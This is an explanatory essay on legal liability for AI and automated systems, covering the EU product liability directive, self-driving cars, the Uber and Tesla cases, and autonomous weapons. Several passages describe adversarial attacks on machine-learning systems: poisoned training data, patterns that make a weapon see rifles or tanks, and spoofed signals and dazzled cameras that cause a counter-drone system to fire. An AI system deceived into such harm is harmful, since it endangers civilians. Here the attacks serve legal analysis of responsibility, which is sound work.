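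The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) counts software as a product. It covers products that first go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into their own law, and by June only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't use the directive against a private company, but may have a claim against the government for the delay.

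Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements, any ability the product has to keep learning and, for a product meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so. The counter-drone system could therefore be defective for missing a hostile drone as well as for firing on a helicopter, so making it extremely cautious wouldn't protect the manufacturer. Printing warnings wouldn't either, because the recitals (explanatory paragraphs in the Council of the European Union's text) rule out avoiding liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

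The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule that it must keep a log;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use;
- the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

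The last presumption can also cover the link between the defect and the harm. It probably matters most for AI, because the injured person can rely on it without explaining how the system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut all four.

Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, whatever their own engineers knew. Another defence is that the defect arose after the sale, but this fails if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control.

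Companies can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover property used only for work. The helicopter's owner would have to sue under other law.

Britain has no equivalent yet. *Product liability*, a Law Commission consultation that opened in October 2026, proposes counting software and AI systems as products and presuming a defect when proof is exceptionally difficult. The commission, which recommends law reforms to Parliament, expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

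### Self-driving cars in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only after the government has authorised it, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that the Act distinguishes cars that can make a whole journey by themselves from cars that may need a person, called the user-in-charge, to take over.

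Prosecutors generally can't charge the user-in-charge over how the car drove itself, but that person must still take over when the car properly signals them to. A company is responsible for the car's driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. Withholding safety information from the authorities or giving them false information is a crime, and a more serious one if somebody dies as a result of the danger that was concealed or misreported.

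An earlier Act, from 2018, makes the car's insurer compensate the injured person first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or whoever else was at fault. This is good for bystanders because an injured pedestrian doesn't have to work out whose software failed.

Many provisions of the 2024 Act were not yet in force at the start of 2026. According to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), wider use of self-driving cars is expected from 2027, and the government still has to decide what data insurers will get. Without that data, an insurer may be unable to tell whether a person or the software was driving.

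The Act requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* reports that the government decided resistance to cyber attack didn't need its own principle. A court would have to look elsewhere for the standard of care against attackers.

### The Uber and Tesla cases

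On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. The investigators also criticised the company's safety culture and its supervision of its drivers.

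In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. It is much easier to prove that a driver was looking at a phone than to prove criminal carelessness in a design that dozens of people worked on.

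The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely control. The term only partly fits Vasquez, who could have watched the road and braked. It would better fit the power station's operator, who has 30 seconds to decide and a screen that may be wrong.

In August 2025, the jury in the civil case *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages,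 according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

Tesla has appealed, and in November it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replies that the driver had a misleading impression of Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Three state attorneys general want the court to cancel the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on the $43 million figure. By early December the court did not appear to have ruled.

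Business groups argue that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang's *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026)). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such verdicts encourage companies to make safer products (Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026)). Both effects are plausible, but neither bears on whether this car was defective. If the verdict survives, it will show that a company can share liability for a crash even when a person was supposed to be supervising, which matters to anyone who relies on an operator's override.

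### The assurance case as evidence

An assurance case can help either side in court. In a negligence claim, the owner can use it as proof of care, since it shows that engineers looked for hazards, paid people to attack the system and had an outsider review the results. But this works only if people did what the document describes. If the operators never had their unannounced exercises, the injured crew can use the same document to prove that the owner knew which precautions were needed and didn't take them.

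An assurance case can also prove that somebody knew about a danger. The invented defeater card about the operator's misleading screen was marked "open". If the system shoots down a helicopter because of that screen, the owner can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

The third use of an assurance case is to record who accepted the risk. The site director's signature could protect an operator whom the company tries to blame, because it shows that someone more senior knew about the screen and decided to go ahead. It is no defence against claims by the people in the helicopter, because they never accepted the risk.

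Under the EU directive, a person with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence, which could well include the assurance case and the red-team report. The court must keep disclosure proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets and order the company to present the material in an understandable form. A dispute over test records has also arisen in a Florida case that may have nothing to do with automation. A family has asked the court to punish Tesla by ending the case in the family's favour, because the company allegedly refused to hand over records of impact tests (Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*).

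### Whether liability discourages candid writing

Engineers who expect a hostile lawyer to read their work may write less of it down, and they have some reason to worry. In *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case about a Ford Pinto that burned after a collision in 1972, the evidence included Ford's own crash tests and the low cost of the fixes it had put off. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

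In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety fix against the lives at stake. British safety practice requires much the same calculation, and a record of an owner's decision that a second sensor cost too much would look terrible beside a photograph of a victim.

But failing to record or disclose a danger is also risky. Under the directive, courts presume that a product was defective if its manufacturer fails to disclose evidence, and the manufacturer can't plead its engineers' ignorance if the wider profession could have found the defect. Under the British Act, withholding safety information about a self-driving car is a crime. An owner who never recorded a danger also can't prove that a reviewer looked at it and found the precautions reasonable.

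There seems to be little direct evidence about how liability changes what people write in assurance cases. Judging only from the incentives, engineers might still record the big dangers but move blunt remarks into phone calls, or into letters to lawyers that a court can't see. That would be a loss, because blunt remarks are often the most useful part of a review.

American law offers a partial model for protecting reviewers' opinions and operators' reports of their own mistakes. Lawyers can't use federal accident investigators' official reports as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can use the underlying facts. A similar rule could keep those opinions and operator reports out of court while leaving test results and signatures available as evidence. Protecting the whole assurance case would be a mistake, since injured people often have no other way to find out what the company knew.

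### When an attacker causes the harm

An attacker who tricks the system into shooting down a helicopter is liable for the harm and guilty of a crime. But attackers are hard to find and seldom have the money to pay, so the injured crew will also seek compensation from the manufacturer and the owner.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability for a defective product isn't reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. The recitals give the example of a person exploiting a security weakness. The crew still has to show that the weakness made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A system probably fails that test if anyone with a cheap transmitter can fool it, but it may pass if a government laboratory needed two years to do so.

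Negligence depends largely on whether the owner should have foreseen the attack. In 1970, Britain's House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable after young offenders slipped away from their sleeping guards and damaged a yacht, because that was what one would expect them to do. In 1987, it held that a company was not liable when vandals set fire to its empty cinema and the fire spread next door, because the company didn't know about the vandals and had no particular reason to expect a fire.

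Lord Goff, one of the judges in the cinema case, allowed an exception for someone who creates a source of danger, such as fireworks, that others can foreseeably set off. A weapon that outsiders can trick into firing seems a much clearer example, so its owner probably can't rely on the general reluctance to hold people liable for what strangers do.

The threat model will be important evidence, because the owner can't call an attack unforeseeable if its own engineers wrote it down. Leaving an attack out doesn't make it unforeseeable either, particularly if somebody has published it or used it at another site. A court can probably judge the owner most fairly by asking how widely the attack was known, how long the owner had to respond, and what a safeguard would have cost. An attack that succeeds the day after it becomes public is little evidence of how careful the owner was, but the owner's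 failure to stop it is hard to excuse six months later.

### Countermeasures in war

In a war, deceiving the enemy is generally lawful, and the side that fires a weapon normally remains responsible for where it lands. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, asks when that responsibility should pass to the person who deceived it. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, imagines an army whose automatic sentry guns have never mistaken villagers for soldiers. Its enemy hands out toy turtles at a market, with a pattern on their shells that makes the guns' software see rifles. The guns kill dozens of people. (The turtle is real. Researchers at MIT made one that Google's image classifier took for a rifle.)

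Kwik's answer depends on what the author of the countermeasure wanted and could foresee.

| What the author wants | Example | Is it an attack by the author? |
|---|---|---|
| To make the system fire on its own side | Corrupted training data makes friendly tanks look hostile | Yes |
| To make it fire on civilians | The turtles | Yes |
| To make it fire at the wrong things, whatever they are | A pattern makes it waste shots on imaginary tanks | Yes, if the author could reasonably foresee the harm |
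| To make it less accurate in general | Tampering makes it err more often in towns | Yes, if the author could reasonably foresee the harm |
| To hide from it | Patches on uniforms make soldiers invisible to it | Normally no |

If the countermeasure is an attack, whoever carries it out takes on an attacker's legal duties, such as checking the target and weighing the expected harm to civilians. The army that owns the guns still has to monitor them, step in when they endanger civilians and make them harder to fool, but Kwik limits these duties to countermeasures that the army could foresee and identify.

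Other lawyers would shift less responsibility to someone who interferes with a weapon. The *Oslo Manual* (2020), by a group of experts on the law of war, shifts it only if that person chooses the weapon's targets or intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. Someone who merely foresees indiscriminate fire may break other rules but doesn't become the attacker. William Boothby, a lawyer who has written widely on weapons, compares some countermeasures to a parry in fencing, which turns a blow aside without using the opponent's sword.

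Kwik replies that treating the pattern as a parry leaves a gap when people can't see it. The owner of the guns can't react to an invisible pattern, so unless the pattern's author has an attacker's duties, nobody is in a position to protect the civilians. This argument is convincing for a pattern used beside a crowded market, but less so for a soldier who wears a confusing pattern only to avoid being shot and may not know what the gun will aim at instead.

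Kwik acknowledges that some cases don't fit the model well. If false messages disrupt a swarm of drones, perhaps neither side can predict what the swarm will do. If the deceived system only advises a commander, one also has to ask whether it was reasonable for the commander to follow the advice. When somebody corrupts a system a month before its owner uses it, the harm may be too remote to foresee.

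The model may also be hard to apply, because it depends on what the enemy intended, which investigators may never learn. An army whose guns have killed civilians has an obvious reason to blame an invisible pattern. Its red-team reports would help to test that excuse, because if its testers had found a similar pattern, the army could have foreseen this one.

### Commanders, states and contractors

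A commander who orders an attack on civilians commits a war crime, whatever weapon is used. Activating a weapon knowing that it will hit civilians is also a crime. An honest mistake usually isn't a crime, because most war crimes require intent or something close to it. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes when they knew or should have known about them. That rule doesn't fit a weapon's error, since a machine can't commit a crime.

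A state's responsibility doesn't depend on finding an individual guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it must pay compensation where a breach of the rules calls for it. But victims usually can't sue a foreign state for what it did in a war, so they depend on their own government to take up the case.

In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing 290 people. The families of the Iranian victims received compensation only after Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

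American victims may be able to sue the company that made a weapon. In *Boyle* (1988), the family of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer was not liable if the government had approved precise specifications, the helicopter conformed to them, and the company had warned the government of the dangers it knew about.

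The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) keeps military contractors' protection from lawsuits narrow. In 2016 a Taliban operative employed under a contract with Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan, killing five people. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him and was primarily responsible. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly injured when he confronted the bomber, sued the company. The court voted six to three to let his claim go ahead, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. It didn't decide whether Fluor was negligent.

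The dissenting judges thought courts would second-guess military decisions, since Fluor was likely to blame the Army for approving a former Taliban member. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), Congress could still give contractors wider protection.

Suppose the military specifies a counter-drone weapon that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot. The manufacturer warns that operators will fail to stop some wrong shots, and the military accepts this. If a veto then comes too late, the manufacturer has a good chance of protection from liability. But if the military asks only for 95% detection and the manufacturer chooses how to achieve it, the case is closer to an example the court gave in *Boyle*, in which a company that agrees to supply an air conditioner of a certain power can still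 be liable for leaving out a safety feature. Most machine-learned software probably resembles this second case, because nobody can specify in advance how it will treat every image.

The warning requirement also gives manufacturers a reason to write candidly about a system's known weaknesses, because a list of them signed by a military officer is about the best proof a company could have that it gave the warning.

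### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody we can fairly blame. The programmers warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly. The commander couldn't predict or control its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

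One reply is that the state is still responsible because it chose to buy and use the weapon, and a soldier who activates it acts for the state, no matter who or what picks the target. The law professor Rebecca Crootof goes further, proposing that states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual is guilty of a crime, much as companies pay for defective products.

This reply deals with compensation much better than with blame. Sparrow asked who deserves condemnation, and a payment from taxpayers doesn't answer that. Such payments aren't reliable either, as the families of the Iranian airliner's victims found. Still, the gap isn't unique to machines, since honest mistakes in war have always killed people without making anyone a criminal. Nobody went to prison over the airliner or the aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, although people were in charge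 throughout.

The greater danger with autonomous weapons is that decisions that are clearly not honest mistakes get spread across so many people that they start to look like accidents. An assurance case can make that harder because it records who accepted the risk and what they knew. If a commander signs a document that approves a weapon only for empty desert and then sends it into a village, the commander is to blame and there is no gap in responsibility.

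### One wrong shot at the power station

As an invented example, suppose the power station is in an EU country that has adopted the directive, and its owner installed the counter-drone system in 2027. The system shoots at a medical helicopter, and the pilot crash-lands in a field. Two crew members are badly injured, and their lost earnings and care costs total €4 million. The helicopter was worth €8 million and belongs to a company. The operator approved the shot after seeing the same misleading picture as the second sensor, and the defeater card about the screen was still open.

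| | Without an attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The helicopter's identification signal fails and low sun dazzles the camera | Someone interferes with the signal and dazzles the camera |
| Manufacturer | Probably owes the crew €4 million for a defective product | Owes the same if the system was easier to fool than the public is entitled to expect |
| Owner | Probably negligent, because it knew about the screen | Probably negligent, because it knew about the screen and its threat model includes forged signals |
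| Operator | Probably not to blame | Probably not to blame |
| Attacker | None | Guilty of a serious crime and liable for the full €12 million |

In the accident case, the manufacturer might argue that the system is allowed one false engagement in ten years and has not exceeded that limit. This defence is weak because the limit sets how much overall risk the reviewer should accept, while the people in a medical helicopter are entitled to expect that nobody will shoot at them. The manufacturer might also blame the owner for leaving the screen as it was, but under the directive this doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the crew. It would have to pay the whole €4 million and then try to recover a share from the owner. If a court put the owner's share at 40%, the manufacturer would get back €1.6 million.

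The helicopter company can't use the directive, so it has to prove negligence. Suppose a separate camera for the operator would have cost €50,000. If the system makes one false engagement every ten years, at a cost of €12 million each, the expected loss is €1.2 million a year. The camera would pay for itself within a year if it prevented only one false engagement in 24. An American judge, Learned Hand, proposed this kind of comparison as a test of negligence in 1947, and here it would favour the helicopter company over the owner.

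A regulator could penalise the owner if it broke a condition of its approval, for example by running software the reviewer hadn't seen. A criminal conviction is less likely. If a crew member had died, prosecutors would probably look at the site director before the operator, and would ask whether the director had hidden the open card from the reviewer, which would be far more serious than misjudging it.

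The state probably isn't responsible for a shot fired by a private company, unless the state failed to regulate such weapons properly. If the police or the army had been running the system, the shot would count as the state's own act. An amendment to the main aviation treaty bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

When an attacker tricks the system into harming someone, liability depends mostly on what people knew about the trick. Suppose somebody had used it against an identical system in another country five weeks earlier. The owner's own rules then required a person to approve every shot until the red team had tested a repair. If the owner followed that rule and the operator was fooled anyway, the open card about the screen is still a problem for the owner. If the owner ignored the rule, its own assurance case is probably the strongest evidence against it.

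Suppose the trick was new, the red team had spent three months looking for something like it, and the owner had already fitted the separate camera, which the attacker also fooled. The owner then has a good defence to negligence. The manufacturer may have one too, if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the weakness with the knowledge available. The injured crew might then have a claim only against an attacker whom the police can't find, and would depend on insurance or a public compensation scheme. A town that lets a company operate a weapon beside it could reasonably require such insurance before the weapon is switched on.
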